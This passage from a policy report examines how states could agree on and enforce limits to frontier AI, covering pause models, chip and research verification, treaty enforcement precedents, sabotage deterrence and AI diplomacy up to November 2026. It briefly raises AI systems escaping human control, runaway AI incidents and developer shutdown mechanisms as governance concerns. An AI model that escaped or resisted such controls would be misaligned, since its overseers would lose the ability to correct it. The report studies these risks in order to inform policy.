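These results come from an illustrative calibration and are not forecasts. Gan borrowed several inputs from the AI Futures Project's scenario, and he says no evidence guides the values he assigns to survival and control. He also fixes the leader's own window at 12 months. If that window also shrinks as chips accumulate, cooperation may end in month 12.4.

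The result is especially sensitive to how dangerous a race is. The main example puts the chance of catastrophe in a race at 40 percent, but the scenario behind it puts the chance at 80 percent. At 80 percent, a country that caught its rival cheating would rather keep waiting than restart the race. The rival would know this, so monitoring could not deter it. After about six months of safety research, the risk falls enough to make the threat of restarting the race believable, but the agreement still fails by month 10.4. At 28 percent, the countries gain so little from a pause that the agreement lasts barely more than a day.

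Cooperation is not guaranteed even where it can last. A country that expects its rival to race gets 1 by racing and 0.6 by waiting, so mutual racing is also an equilibrium. A 32 percent chance of being caught may deter a government that weighs its payoffs as the model assumes, but a government that cheated anyway would have a 68 percent chance of escaping detection. By Gan's formula, cutting that chance to 10 percent at the start of the pause would cost each country 5.2, more than three times what the pause is worth to it.

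Gan's model also leaves out Coe and Vaynman's problem, the harm that openness can do, and counts monitoring only as an expense, like inspectors' salaries. If the most intrusive inspections either army would tolerate took 25 months on average to find a breach, the window would have to be at least 9.6 months, and cooperation would end within the first year, however cheap the inspectors were.

Other omissions make Gan's analysis too pessimistic. He treats being overtaken as a defeat, but in his simulation a leader that restarts on schedule still finishes first. He also assumes that governments keep accumulating chips while research is paused. If they stopped adding chips too, the window would stay at about 12 months.

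### What inspectors would check

*How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares eight proposals for AI agreements, whose many measures include capping the number of chips. It sorts the measures by three tasks: making sure that declared data centres follow the rules, directing newly made chips to declared sites, and finding undeclared chips.

Most proposals concentrate on the declared sites. Inspectors and sealed cameras would watch them, meters would record their power and data use, and auditors would rerun samples of the work to check the company's description of it. If doubts remained, the operator could switch the site off. Koopmanschap and Barten expect these measures to work. They are also fairly confident about checks on new chips, because a handful of companies dominate the supply chain. The Taiwanese firm TSMC makes nearly all advanced processors, and the Dutch firm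 ASML makes all the machines that print the finest circuits.

They expect enforcement to fail first in the search for undeclared chips. They define an "enforcement breaking point" as the amount of computing power below which a measure stops working. If developers learn to build dangerous systems with fewer chips, more buildings could house the chips, and those buildings would be harder to tell from ordinary ones. Epoch AI, a research organisation, has traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that own them, but it has located the sites of only 15 percent. It looked only for large sites and used public sources, so governments could do better. If every new chip went to a declared site, inspectors would have to search only once, when the agreement began. The comparison covers only technical feasibility, not sovereignty, so it does not show whether a government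 would admit the inspectors.

States need to check research as well as chips, because better methods can produce stronger models from the same hardware. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) lists 28 possible ways to verify limits on research. Many have precedents. Inspectors under the Chemical Weapons Convention may interview a factory's staff, and the US nuclear regulator has kept resident inspectors at every American nuclear power plant since 1978. Rewards could encourage whistleblowers, as they do in American financial regulation, where the authorities have paid more than $2 billion since 2010.

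Interviews are practical because perhaps only tens of thousands of people have the skills to advance frontier AI. Their small number will matter less as AI systems take over the research, since these systems are easier to copy and harder to find than people. Scher adds that some of the methods are not ready for use. States also may not use the inspection rights they have. The Chemical Weapons Convention lets any member demand a short-notice inspection anywhere in another member's territory, but no member has ever done so.

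AI makes the trade-off between proof and security severe in some ways, because the same data centre may serve hospitals, train new models and work for the armed forces. *Dual Use Deception* (Vaynman and Volpe, 2023) describes a related dilemma, in which states want to limit a technology's military uses without losing its valuable civilian ones. Some proposed tools would limit what inspectors see, much as covers did for warheads. For example, an AI system could read a company's code and report only possible violations. But each government would have to be sure that the system was reading the right code and that nobody had tampered with it. No such tool yet has a track record like that of the sensor at the missile factory.

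### How a pause would end

Governments will also want to know how they can leave an agreement. Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, looked at treaties on weapons and the environment and found none that specifies when its purpose has been achieved. Their exit terms mostly cover members that want to leave early. New START and the Biological Weapons Convention both let a member withdraw on three months' notice if it judges for itself that "extraordinary events" have endangered its supreme interests.

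The ideal condition for relaxing limits on AI would be that development has become safe, but experts do not agree on how to establish that. A simpler test, such as a year without serious accidents, would be easy to verify but could be badly wrong, since the weaker systems in use during a pause may behave well even if stronger ones would not. Finke therefore recommends a first term of five years, during which a new organisation would work out the conditions for relaxing the limits. These conditions would have to cover AI that escapes control, catastrophic misuse and severe social disruption. If governments could not agree on them by the end of the term, they could extend the pause by two years or let it lapse.

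A member could leave earlier on four months' notice, roughly the shortest time in which anyone has built a frontier data centre. The notice would give the others time to react to a government that left openly, but they would still depend on inspectors to catch one that stayed in and cheated.

If the agreement has a fixed end date, developers who expect it to lapse will spend its last months preparing to build. Unless governments have also limited chips, those developers will have far more computing power than when the pause began.

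## What makes states join treaties and keep them

Inspectors can report a breach, but other governments still have to punish it. They can retaliate, restrict trade, withhold money or use force. All of these work better against a small country than against a great power, and retaliation may come too late if the forbidden technology is dangerous enough.

### Retaliation in later rounds

In the earlier race example, each country got 66.5 if both cooperated by being careful (*R*), 45.5 if both raced (*P*) and 80 if it cheated by racing against a careful rival (*T*). Now the two countries face this choice repeatedly, and each answers a breach by racing in every later round. The weight of each round relative to the one before is again *d*.

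Staying careful is worth *R*/(1 − *d*). Cheating is worth *T* now and *P* in every later round, or *T* + *dP*/(1 − *d*). Staying careful is at least as good if

*d* ≥ (*T* − *R*)/(*T* − *P*)

With these payoffs, that is 13.5/34.5, or 0.39. If a round lasts a year, a government would fail the test only if it cared very little about next year.

The test gets harder to pass when cheating takes longer to discover. Harstad points out that a cheater can expect the others to keep their promises until they notice the cheating. If they take ten years to notice, a government must value each year at least 91 percent as much as the year before to pass the test, and a leader facing an election may not. He adds that after the single decision to join a treaty, a state must decide every day whether to comply.

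Governments that are too impatient for a strict treaty can still keep a weaker one, and they can also reduce the temptation to cheat. A country that has built plenty of wind and solar power gains little by going back to coal. Harstad finds that a climate treaty may therefore need members to invest more in clean technology than would otherwise be best. But the same investment can make cheating harder to deter, because a country that no longer wants to burn coal can't convincingly threaten to do so if others cheat.

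### When there may be no later round

Retaliation deters cheating only if it can still hurt the cheater. Let *s* be the chance that one breach gives a country a permanent lead, so that it gets 80 in every later round whatever its rival does. The weight it must give the future to keep it from cheating then rises to 0.39/(1 − *s*), which is 0.78 when *s* is 50 percent. Above 61 percent, even a government that cared about the distant future as much as the present would cheat.

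If breaking a treaty causes a catastrophe, nobody is left to retaliate. Fear of the catastrophe may deter a government, but the threat of later punishment adds no further deterrent. Trade agreements can survive many violations because members retaliate, negotiate and carry on. But if each violation carries a 20 percent risk of catastrophe, as racing alone does in the example, five violations bring the total risk to 67 percent, however harshly the other side responds to each.

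Responding to a breach by racing is also dangerous. When both countries race, the risk of catastrophe is 35 percent per round, so their chance of avoiding it for five rounds is only 12 percent. Both would be better off if the first breach were forgiven, but a government that expects forgiveness has less reason to comply. An agreement on such a technology needs penalties that take effect quickly and do not endanger the countries imposing them.

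### How the ozone treaty drew everyone in

The Montreal Protocol of 1987 had a penalty of this kind. It limits chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), which manufacturers used in refrigerators, spray cans and foam. CFCs destroy the ozone layer, which shields life from ultraviolet light. Members may not trade CFCs with non-members or import products containing CFCs from them.

An invented example with ten countries shows why a trade barrier between those that give up CFCs and those that don't can change a country's decision. Each country loses 3 by giving up CFCs, after counting its own benefit from a healthier ozone layer. Whichever side of the barrier it is on, it also loses 1 for every country on the other side.

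| Other countries that have joined | Loss from joining | Loss from staying out |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12 | 0 |
| 3 | 9 | 3 |
| 6 | 6 | 6 |
| 9 | 3 | 9 |

Without the trade ban, a country would always do better by 3 if it stayed out. With the ban, a country does better to join once more than six others have, so the free-rider problem becomes a coordination game. The difficulty is getting more than six countries to join. The protocol's drafters therefore delayed its start until at least eleven countries, together accounting for two-thirds of the world's consumption, had ratified it, so that no country had to cut off trade with most of the world by joining first.

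The threat was believable because members lost little by carrying it out. The ban protected their manufacturers from competitors that still used cheap CFCs.

The Montreal Protocol's restrictions on trade with non-members were less of a threat to countries with huge home markets. China and India stayed out at first, arguing that rich countries had caused the damage to the ozone layer and should pay to repair it. The treaty already gave poorer countries ten extra years to comply, and in 1990 its members also agreed to set up a fund to cover the added cost of switching away from ozone-depleting chemicals. The fund has since paid out billions of dollars. China joined the treaty in 1991 and India in 1992.

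Replacing CFCs was also cheap. DuPont, an American company that made about a quarter of the world's supply, announced its support for international limits in 1986 and could expect to sell the substitutes. In 1988 the US Environmental Protection Agency estimated that the protocol would cost the United States $21 billion and bring it long-run benefits of about $3.6 trillion, mainly by preventing deaths from skin cancer. The estimated benefits were over $1.3 trillion even if no other country acted. The United States, the biggest consumer, therefore had no reason to free ride, and the trade ban and the fund were needed only to bring in other countries.

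By 2009 every member of the United Nations had joined the Montreal Protocol. Countries have phased out 98 percent of ozone-depleting substances, according to *Lessons for COP30*. A 2022 scientific assessment projected that the ozone layer would return to its 1980 state around 2040 over most of the world and around 2066 over Antarctica.

In 2018 scientists reported that emissions of CFC-11, a chemical banned under the Montreal Protocol, had been rising for several years. Monitoring stations in South Korea and Japan traced much of the increase to eastern China. The Chinese authorities cracked down on illegal producers, and emissions soon fell again. Governments could not use this kind of air monitoring to detect a secret AI project in another country.

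### Climate clubs

Governments have already used the Montreal Protocol against some greenhouse gases. Many of the chemicals that replaced CFCs do not harm the ozone layer but strongly warm the climate. The Kigali Amendment of 2016 phases them down and, from 2033, bans trade in them with countries outside the amendment. The US Senate approved it in 2022 by 69 votes to 27, with support from American manufacturers that already had substitutes to sell.

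Carbon dioxide is much harder to control this way. Nearly every product takes energy to make, so a ban on trade in everything made with fossil fuels would stop most trade and hurt members as much as outsiders. The economist William Nordhaus proposed a milder penalty in *Climate Clubs* (2015). Members would agree on a minimum price for carbon emissions and charge a small, uniform tariff on all imports from non-members, regardless of how much pollution the goods had caused.

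Nordhaus tested this in a model with 15 countries and regions. Without a tariff, no club that cut emissions much was stable. With a carbon price of $25 a tonne, a tariff of about 2 percent brought in nearly every region. At $50 a tonne, it took a tariff of about 5 percent, and at $100, even a 10 percent tariff could not sustain a large club.

The earlier ten-country climate example shows why deeper treaties need larger penalties. A country in a treaty of four gained 1.5 by leaving, so a penalty slightly above that would keep it in. When all ten cooperated fully, each could gain 31.5 by leaving.

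The model leaves out some serious obstacles. Nordhaus assumed that countries outside the club would not retaliate with tariffs, and he accepted that governments would have to change international trade law to allow the penalty. Starting a club would also be costly for a small group, because it would be taxing its trade with most of the world. The Group of Seven, the main rich democracies, set up a "Climate Club" in 2022, but the club has no tariffs and is mostly a forum for discussion.

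The European Union has gone further on its own, and since January 2026 has put a carbon charge on imports of steel, aluminium, cement, fertiliser, hydrogen and electricity. The charge is reduced by any carbon price the exporter has already paid at home, which gives other governments a reason to tax carbon themselves and keep the revenue. But it covers only the emissions from a few products, so it is a much weaker penalty than a tariff on all imports.

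### Chips as a reason to join

An AI agreement could restrict trade in the chips that train the most capable models. Koopmanschap and Barten describe a system in which members forbid transfers of chips and chip-making equipment to outsiders by default, and halt production at factories that inspectors can't track. Only three companies make the high-bandwidth memory these chips need, and a secret factory for frontier chips is not feasible today. Koopmanschap and Barten propose these controls to catch violators, but the controls could also give countries a reason to join, because a country that stayed out would lose its supply of chips.

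That would be a strong reason for most countries but a weaker one for China, because China makes its own chips, though less advanced ones, and a ban gives its companies more reason to improve them. The United States already restricts chip sales to China in order to slow a rival. To use the restrictions as an incentive, it would have to offer to lift them once China joined and convince China that a later president would not bring them back.

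Payments might help too. Members could offer poorer countries cheap access to approved AI systems, much as the ozone fund paid for new refrigerators. Such offers would do little for the United States or China, which can afford AI systems without help.

Frontier AI also lacks a good substitute, whereas refrigerators work about as well without CFCs. Specialised systems, such as those that predict the shapes of proteins, could do some of what people want from frontier AI with less danger, but none offers the military and economic advantages that governments hope for from superintelligence. The United States was also sure enough that it would benefit from cutting CFCs that it would have done so even if no other country did, but no government has been that sure about stopping frontier AI.

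### Do treaties change what states do?

The success in Montreal may be unusual. Steven Hoffman and colleagues searched for every statistical study of whether a treaty had worked, and published the results in 2022 as *International treaties have mostly failed to produce their intended effects*. Hoffman writes for Democracy Without Borders that the team went through 24,096 records and found 224 such studies. The researchers then pooled the results of the 82 higher-quality studies in a meta-analysis.

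Treaties on trade and finance consistently had the effects their drafters intended. The researchers found no measurable effect for treaties on the environment, human rights, humanitarian crises, the sea or security. They also compared enforcement with procedures for complaints, oversight and transparency in treaties outside trade and finance. Only enforcement, such as financial sanctions or expulsion, seemed to help.

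Poirier and Hoffman conclude in *Most Existing International Treaties Do Not Work* that new treaties without enforcement are unlikely to be worth the effort, except in trade and finance. They report that the UN Convention on the Rights of the Child had the most harmful effects of any treaty in the review, including an increase in child labour. They suggest that repressive governments may sign human rights treaties for the diplomatic rewards, knowing they will face little penalty for breaking them.

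These results are difficult to interpret because states choose which treaties to join. Suppose that 40 of 100 countries already limit their fishing, and that 36 of those 40 join a fishing treaty, along with 6 of the other 60. Then 86 percent of members and 7 percent of non-members limit their fishing, even though the treaty has not changed what any country does. The political scientist Jana von Stein made this objection in 2005 to research on an International Monetary Fund rule against currency restrictions. She argued that much of the rule's apparent effect came from states signing up when they were already prepared to comply.

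The bias can also make a useful treaty look useless or harmful, if the countries with the worst problems are the keenest to sign because they want help or a better reputation. The finding on enforcement has a similar weakness. Governments may accept penalties mainly when they already intend to comply, so penalties and compliance would appear together even if the penalties did nothing. Careful researchers try to correct for such differences, but they can't observe a government's intentions.

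The method is especially weak for security treaties. The review covered only treaties among more than two countries, which excludes New START and the other main agreements between Washington and Moscow. Nearly every state belongs to the Non-Proliferation Treaty, so there are few outsiders to compare with its members, and nuclear war, the main event such treaties exist to prevent, has not happened with or without them. The ozone treaty also lacks a comparison group, since it has no non-members left.

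The review is therefore good evidence that signing a treaty alone seldom changes much, but weaker evidence that any particular arms agreement failed. Its finding on enforcement fits what happened with ozone. However, penalties between countries depend on other states to impose them and bear the burden, whereas courts and regulators can collect penalties inside a country, as the EU can when it fines an AI company.

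### A nuclear treaty with five exceptions

Under the Non-Proliferation Treaty, the states that gave up the least do most of the work of getting others to join and comply. The treaty lets five states keep nuclear weapons because they had tested a bomb before 1967: the United States, the Soviet Union (now Russia), Britain, France and China. The other members let the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the UN's nuclear inspectorate, check their nuclear material. In return for giving up the bomb, they get access to civilian nuclear technology, and the five promise to negotiate in good faith towards disarmament.

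President John F. Kennedy warned in 1963 that 15 to 25 countries might have nuclear weapons in the 1970s. Today nine countries have them. Five are recognized as nuclear-weapon states under the Non-Proliferation Treaty. Of the other four, India, Israel and Pakistan never joined the treaty, and North Korea left it.

American protection and pressure, as well as the treaty, have limited the spread of nuclear weapons. Many countries that could have built a bomb relied on American protection instead, and the United States used that dependence as leverage. In the 1970s it pressed South Korea and Taiwan, both of which needed its troops or weapons, to stop work that could have led to a bomb. The political scientist Nicholas Miller argued in *The Secret Success of Nonproliferation Sanctions* (2014) that American threats work mainly by deterring governments from starting a weapons programme, because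 they fear losing American trade and aid. Governments that start one anyway have less to lose, so the sanctions that are imposed usually fail.

If the IAEA's board finds that a country has broken its inspection agreement, it can report the case to the Security Council, which can impose sanctions. The five states that the Non-Proliferation Treaty recognizes as nuclear powers also hold the vetoes there, so each can block sanctions against itself or an ally, including any for failing to disarm.

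Other members resent this. The United Nations' *Review Conference Ends without Consensus Outcome amid Rising Nuclear Risks* records that the treaty's review conference in May 2026 was the third in a row to end without agreement. According to Arms Control Today's *2026 NPT Review Conference Stymied by Disputes*, the American delegation insisted on criticising Iran in the final document, while Iran objected that the text no longer condemned the American and Israeli attacks on its nuclear sites. Chatham House's *Global cooperation on nuclear disarmament looks even further away* (2026) also blames the five nuclear-weapon states for resisting serious talks about disarmament.

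### A way around the veto

Iran's case shows both how far the great powers can cooperate against a smaller state and how that cooperation breaks down. From 2006 to 2010, all five permanent members of the UN Security Council allowed several resolutions demanding that Iran stop enriching uranium, which produces fuel for reactors and, if taken further, material for bombs. In 2015 Iran accepted strict limits and close inspection in exchange for relief from sanctions.

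The negotiators thought Russia or China might one day veto an attempt to restore the sanctions, so they reversed the usual procedure. Under a mechanism known as snapback, if a party to the deal complained that Iran was in serious breach, the old UN sanctions would return automatically unless the Council voted to continue the relief. Any permanent member could veto that vote, so one great power could restore the sanctions even if the others objected.

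The United States left the deal in 2018, although the IAEA was still reporting that Iran was keeping within the deal's limits. Iran began to exceed them the following year. Britain, France and Germany triggered snapback in August 2025. A last attempt to extend the relief won 4 of the Council's 15 votes, with 9 against, according to the United Nations' *Security Council Fails to Adopt Resolution Extending Joint Comprehensive Plan of Action*. The sanctions returned the next day.

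The snapback mechanism restored UN sanctions on Iran but could not guarantee that anyone would monitor them. In September 2026, Russia and China vetoed a resolution to keep the UN experts who monitored the sanctions, although it had 11 votes in favour (Lederer, 2026, *Russia and China veto US proposal for UN experts to keep monitoring*). Russia argues that the Security Council's involvement ended in October 2025, when the resolution behind the 2015 nuclear deal expired (Anadolu Agency, 2026, *Russia, China veto UN Security Council Iran sanctions panel in contentious session*). Negotiators who want to copy snapback for AI would have to protect both the penalty and the inspectors' mandate from a veto.

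### What bombing did to Iran's programme

On 12 June 2025 the IAEA's board found Iran in breach of its inspection agreement. Israel started bombing Iranian nuclear sites the next day, and the United States struck three of them on 22 June. The two countries attacked Iran again on 28 February 2026, starting a longer war.

The strikes destroyed or badly damaged the three enrichment plants known to be operating. Iranian officials say the damage has stopped enrichment. But the agency estimates that Iran already had 440.9 kilograms of uranium enriched to 60 percent, close to the roughly 90 percent used in weapons. By an IAEA measure, that is enough for ten bombs if Iran enriches it further, and the agency and Western governments believe most of it survived, according to Dawn's *UN nuclear watchdog report says Iran must allow inspections*.

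Inspectors had checked almost all of this uranium before the strikes. They stopped work when the bombing began, and the IAEA pulled them out of Iran by the end of the month. In its June report, *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement* (2026), the IAEA says it can no longer give the size, composition or location of Iran's stockpile. It had seen vehicles come and go at a tunnel entrance in Isfahan, where Iran had stored some of the material, but only in commercial satellite images.

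Iran had also declared a fourth enrichment plant, at Isfahan, the day before the first attack. Inspectors had to cancel a visit planned for 13 June. The agency still does not know exactly where the plant is or whether it holds nuclear material, according to Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026). Murphy (2026) reports in *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume at bombed* that inspectors visited only the undamaged power station at Bushehr in the autumn of 2026.

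Western governments accuse Iran of stonewalling. Iran's ambassador replied that blaming his country reverses cause and effect, according to *Iran rejects unlimited IAEA inspections amid continued military threats* (2026), a report by the Iranian state outlet Press TV. Each side has a point. Iran had cut back inspections long before the attacks, and since February 2021 the IAEA had been unable to visit the workshops that make centrifuges, the machines that enrich uranium. But an inspector who found the missing uranium might also show Israel and the United States where to bomb next. The same problem kept Saddam Hussein from opening Iraq to inspectors.

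Iran may now leave the treaty. The head of the Iranian parliament's security committee said in November 2026 that parliament was ready to pass a withdrawal law quickly once the country's leaders decided to leave, according to Parlamentskaya Gazeta's *Fars* (2026).

Earlier attacks also had mixed results. Israel destroyed an Iraqi reactor in 1981, and the historian Målfrid Braut-Hegghammer found that this pushed Saddam into a secret and more determined weapons programme. Israel bombed a Syrian reactor in 2007, and Syria never rebuilt it. Bombing is most likely to work when a programme depends on one building that the country can't easily replace, but Iran had many sites, trained scientists and a stockpile it could move.

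### Deterrence by sabotage

In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang argue that the threat of sabotage could prevent a race for AI dominance. Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, Schmidt used to run Google, and Wang founded the data company Scale AI. They call this form of deterrence Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM, after the Cold War doctrine of mutual assured destruction.

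*The Manhattan Trap* argues that rivals have strong reasons to stop a state that is close to superintelligence, because that state might dominate them or lose control of the system. They could start with spying and hidden cyberattacks, go on to open attacks on power supplies, and finally bomb data centres. A government that expects this will not try to build superintelligence. The threat of such attacks addresses the main weakness of retaliation in later rounds, because rivals act before the state benefits from its breach.

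We can use the race payoffs to estimate how likely successful sabotage must be for the threat to deter racing. Country A gets 66.5 if both countries are careful and 80 if it races alone. If successful sabotage would leave it with 40, racing stops being worthwhile once the chance of this exceeds about 34 percent.

But B must also be willing to carry out the threat. B gets 32 if it lets A race. If successful sabotage would bring B back to 66.5 and has an even chance of working, sabotage is worth about 49 to B on average, before counting the danger of war. If a war would leave B with nothing, B will attempt sabotage only if it thinks the chance of starting one is below about 35 percent.

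Critics such as Jason Ross Arnold, in *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025), doubt that governments would know when to act. A missile launch is unmistakable, but a dangerous training run may look like ordinary commercial work, and a better algorithm may leave no outward sign. A government could miss a real attempt to build superintelligence or attack a harmless project. Hendrycks and Adam Khoja reply in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (2025) that deterrence can work without a perfectly clear line, and they suggest watching for AI research that runs with little or no human involvement. Spies could probably learn something about a project with thousands of employees, but less once AI does most of the research.

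Sabotage also might not stop a project for long. In *Mutual Sabotage of AI Probably Won't Work* (2025), Peter Wildeford and Oscar Delaney argue that MAIM lacks much of what made nuclear deterrence stable. Iran's missing uranium suggests one reason sabotage might fail. An attack can wreck a data centre, but its owner may have copied the trained model and the research elsewhere, and outsiders may know less about the programme after the attack than before. Defenders of MAIM can answer that a copied model still needs chips to run, and that a country that loses many of its best chips may take a long time to replace them.

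The biggest doubt is whether a nuclear power would take the risk. Israel and the United States bombed countries that could not retaliate with nuclear weapons. American officials considered attacking China's nuclear programme before its first test in 1964, and Soviet officials considered it in 1969, when China already had the bomb, but neither country attacked. Hidden sabotage is less likely to start a war. Stuxnet, a computer worm widely attributed to the United States and Israel, destroyed about a thousand Iranian centrifuges around 2009 without starting a war. But Iran soon replaced them, so a rival that relied on sabotage would have to keep finding new ways to get in.

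The threat of sabotage could even make a race harder to control. A government that fears sabotage will want to hide its data centres, scatter them or put them underground, which would also make them harder to inspect. A government that thinks it will soon be unable to sabotage its rival may attack early, even if the rival has done nothing forbidden. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang recommend building data centres away from cities, making clear in advance which actions would bring which response, and using inspections to reassure rivals. The United States and China would need to agree on much of this, so the threat of sabotage could more easily support a treaty than replace one.

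## What states have agreed about AI so far

Governments have not yet written an AI treaty that the threat of sabotage could support. Since November 2023 they have signed several declarations and one binding convention, and the United States and China have made some arrangements of their own. Nothing in this record limits how capable an AI system may become or lets a foreign inspector into a data centre. These are the main items as of December 2026:

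| Agreement | Who signed | Does it bind? | What signatories promise | Who checks | How a state leaves |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley Declaration, November 2023 | 28 countries and the EU, including the US and China | No | To study the risks together and meet again | Nobody | It stops taking part |
| Seoul Ministerial Statement, May 2024 | 27 countries and the EU, including the US but not China | No | To work out thresholds for severe risk | Nobody | It stops taking part |
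| Council of Europe convention, open since September 2024 | Signatories include the US, Britain and the EU, but not China | Yes, for states that ratify, once five have | To keep the use of AI in line with human rights, democracy and the rule of law | National oversight bodies, with reports to the other parties | Three months' notice |
| Paris summit statement, February 2025 | About 60 countries, including China but not the US or Britain | No | To promote open and inclusive AI | Nobody | It stops taking part |
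| UN Scientific Panel and Global Dialogue, August 2025 | The General Assembly, without a vote | No | To review the evidence and meet every year | Nobody | It stays away |
| New Delhi Declaration, February 2026 | 88 countries and organisations, including the US and China | No | To spread access to AI and skills | Nobody | It stops taking part |
| US-China dialogue and incident channel, September 2026 | The US and China | No | To exchange views and open a line for AI incidents | Nobody | It stops answering |
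| Paris Call, November 2026 | Nine governments and nine companies, but not the US or China | No | To develop common tests and share warnings | National authorities and some outside evaluators | It stops taking part |
| Understanding on military AI, November 2026 | Donald Trump and Xi Jinping, according to the US treasury secretary | No published text | To keep humans involved in military decisions | Nobody | It changes its mind |

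### From Bletchley to New Delhi

At the first AI summit, held at Bletchley Park in England, the United States, China and 26 other countries accepted that the most capable models could cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm". They promised to study the danger together and backed an international scientific report led by the Canadian researcher Yoshua Bengio.

Six months later in Seoul, governments came closest to discussing a limit. Ministers agreed that by the next summit, in France, they would work out thresholds, meaning levels of capability at which an AI system would pose severe risks without adequate safeguards. China attended but did not sign.

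The French summit produced no thresholds. Its final statement was mostly about making AI open, inclusive and sustainable. The United States and Britain refused to sign it, for nearly opposite reasons. Vice President JD Vance warned that too much regulation could kill a growing industry, while the British government wanted more on national security and on how global governance would work in practice.

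In New Delhi the United States signed again, but this required little of it because the declaration was voluntary and dealt mainly with spreading the benefits of AI. Michael Kratsios, who directs science and technology policy at the White House, said at the same summit that his government totally rejected global governance of AI.

The New Delhi declaration has roughly three times as many signatories as the Bletchley declaration, but its promises are weaker. Climate negotiators have also gained members by asking less of them. Even a shallow climate treaty can require some effort, though, while a government can endorse the New Delhi declaration without changing anything it does.

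### The binding convention and the UN bodies

The Council of Europe, which drew up the convention, is a human rights organisation of 46 countries, separate from the European Union. Countries outside Europe can join the convention. Parties must protect people whose rights AI systems affect, set up oversight at home and report to one another.

The convention's exemptions cover most of what matters for catastrophic risk. Parties need not apply it to activities that protect their national security, and it does not cover national defence or most research on systems not yet in use. An army could therefore train a superintelligence without breaching the convention. Each party can also choose whether private companies must follow the convention's principles or other suitable rules. The drafters were trying to protect people from unjust or unaccountable uses of AI, and a treaty can achieve that aim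 without addressing the arms race.

In 2024 the UN General Assembly adopted an American resolution on safe AI and a Chinese one on helping poorer countries build their own AI capacity, and each government backed the other's resolution. In August 2025 the Assembly created two permanent bodies. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI has 40 experts who serve in a personal capacity and review research on non-military AI. The Global Dialogue on AI Governance is a yearly meeting of governments and others. Xinhua's *UN chief calls for cooperation to set up guardrails for AI* (2026) reports that António Guterres, the UN Secretary-General, says the Dialogue gives every country a voice and the Panel gives them all the same evidence.

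American support did not last. When the Assembly appointed the Panel's members in February 2026, 117 countries voted in favour, and only the United States and Paraguay voted against. The American delegation called the Panel an overreach by the UN.

The Panel might still help if it reduced uncertainty about where the danger begins, since that kind of uncertainty undermined cooperation in the threshold experiments. But it can't compel companies or governments to hand over data, and companies hold much of the best evidence about frontier AI.

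### The Paris Call

Loss of control returned to the agenda on 9 November 2026, when French president Emmanuel Macron brought governments and companies together in Paris. The Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026) lists six governments and ten companies as signatories. The Government of the Netherlands' *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026), dated a day later, lists nine of each. Britain, Japan and Sierra Leone had joined, and the Japanese firm Sakana AI is missing. Both lists include OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft but not Google or Meta.

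Developers make the firmest promise, which is to install mechanisms to shut down their models, including during training and internal use. They also promise to support outside evaluation, but only "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk". Governments promise to offer whistleblowers confidential channels. Everyone agrees to work towards common tests, publish results that are not sensitive and warn one another of serious incidents. They left open whether a new body should handle those warnings, agreeing only to explore "whether a cooperation mechanism would help".

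The signatories do not seem to have agreed on all the wording. In the Canadian version, they want immediate results in transparency, incident reporting and risk management. The Dutch version and the official French one, the Élysée's *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026), add verification to that list. None of the versions explains who would verify what.

Stanciuc (2026) reports in *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* that CeSIA, a French AI safety group, thinks the Paris Call is too weak. The text supports this view, since it sets no deadlines, no maximum level of risk and no penalty for a company that breaks its word. Its value depends on whether national authorities turn the promises into law, as the EU has partly done with its AI Act.

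### How Washington and Beijing started talking

American and Chinese officials held their first formal talks on AI in Geneva in May 2024. That November, Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed that humans should keep control of the decision to use nuclear weapons, and both governments put this in writing. Official talks on AI then lapsed for about two years. *中美应共同推进人工智能安全建设* (Xiao, 2026), an article by a security scholar at Tsinghua University in Beijing, argues that the two countries have since begun to agree on the importance of AI safety. Her examples are statements by the heads of AI laboratories in both countries, which are weaker evidence than government statements would be.

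Trump and Xi agreed to restart the AI talks when they met in Beijing in May 2026. The Chinese foreign ministry said the two leading AI powers needed to work together to develop and govern the technology (Xinhua, *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI*, 2026). Expectations were modest, and the consultant Paul Triolo thought the two sides would try to settle basic terms, "like what defines a frontier AI model" (Washington Examiner, *US and China reportedly set to have artificial intelligence talks in September*).

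Xi Jinping visited Washington from 23 to 25 September. The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) on the visit announced a "U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" on the technology's risks and benefits, and a communication channel for "SI incidents". China published its own list of eight results in Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026). The dialogue and the channel are together the seventh item.

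Neither the United States nor China defined what counts as an AI incident. Stan (2026) reports in *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel* that before the summit the United States had proposed an alert system for AI incidents that threaten national security. Berkowitz (2026) writes in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that it is unclear what the two sides would have to tell each other.

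In September 1986, five months after the explosion at the Chernobyl nuclear power station, governments opened for signature a treaty that requires a state to report any accident likely to release dangerous radiation across its borders. The United States and the Soviet Union both signed it. The AI channel has no such duty, so each government can decide whether to call.

A government may often prefer not to report an AI accident, because a report would reveal how advanced its systems are and that it lost control of one. A rival that fears being overtaken might use that information to plan sabotage. Officials can also refuse to answer, as China's defence minister did when he declined a call from his American counterpart after the United States shot down a Chinese balloon in February 2023. Still, a channel between governments that officials use only sometimes could prevent a war if they use it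 when a runaway AI system looks like a deliberate attack.

The Chinese list also includes a plan for the two countries' militaries to sign a memorandum on crisis communication as soon as possible. In ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026), the Beijing analyst Wang Zichen suggests that contact between officials and between militaries could make relations more durable than friendship between two leaders.

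### What the leaders agreed in Shenzhen

Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November 2026. They agreed to set "minimum guardrails" for AI and discussed superintelligence without defining it, according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026).

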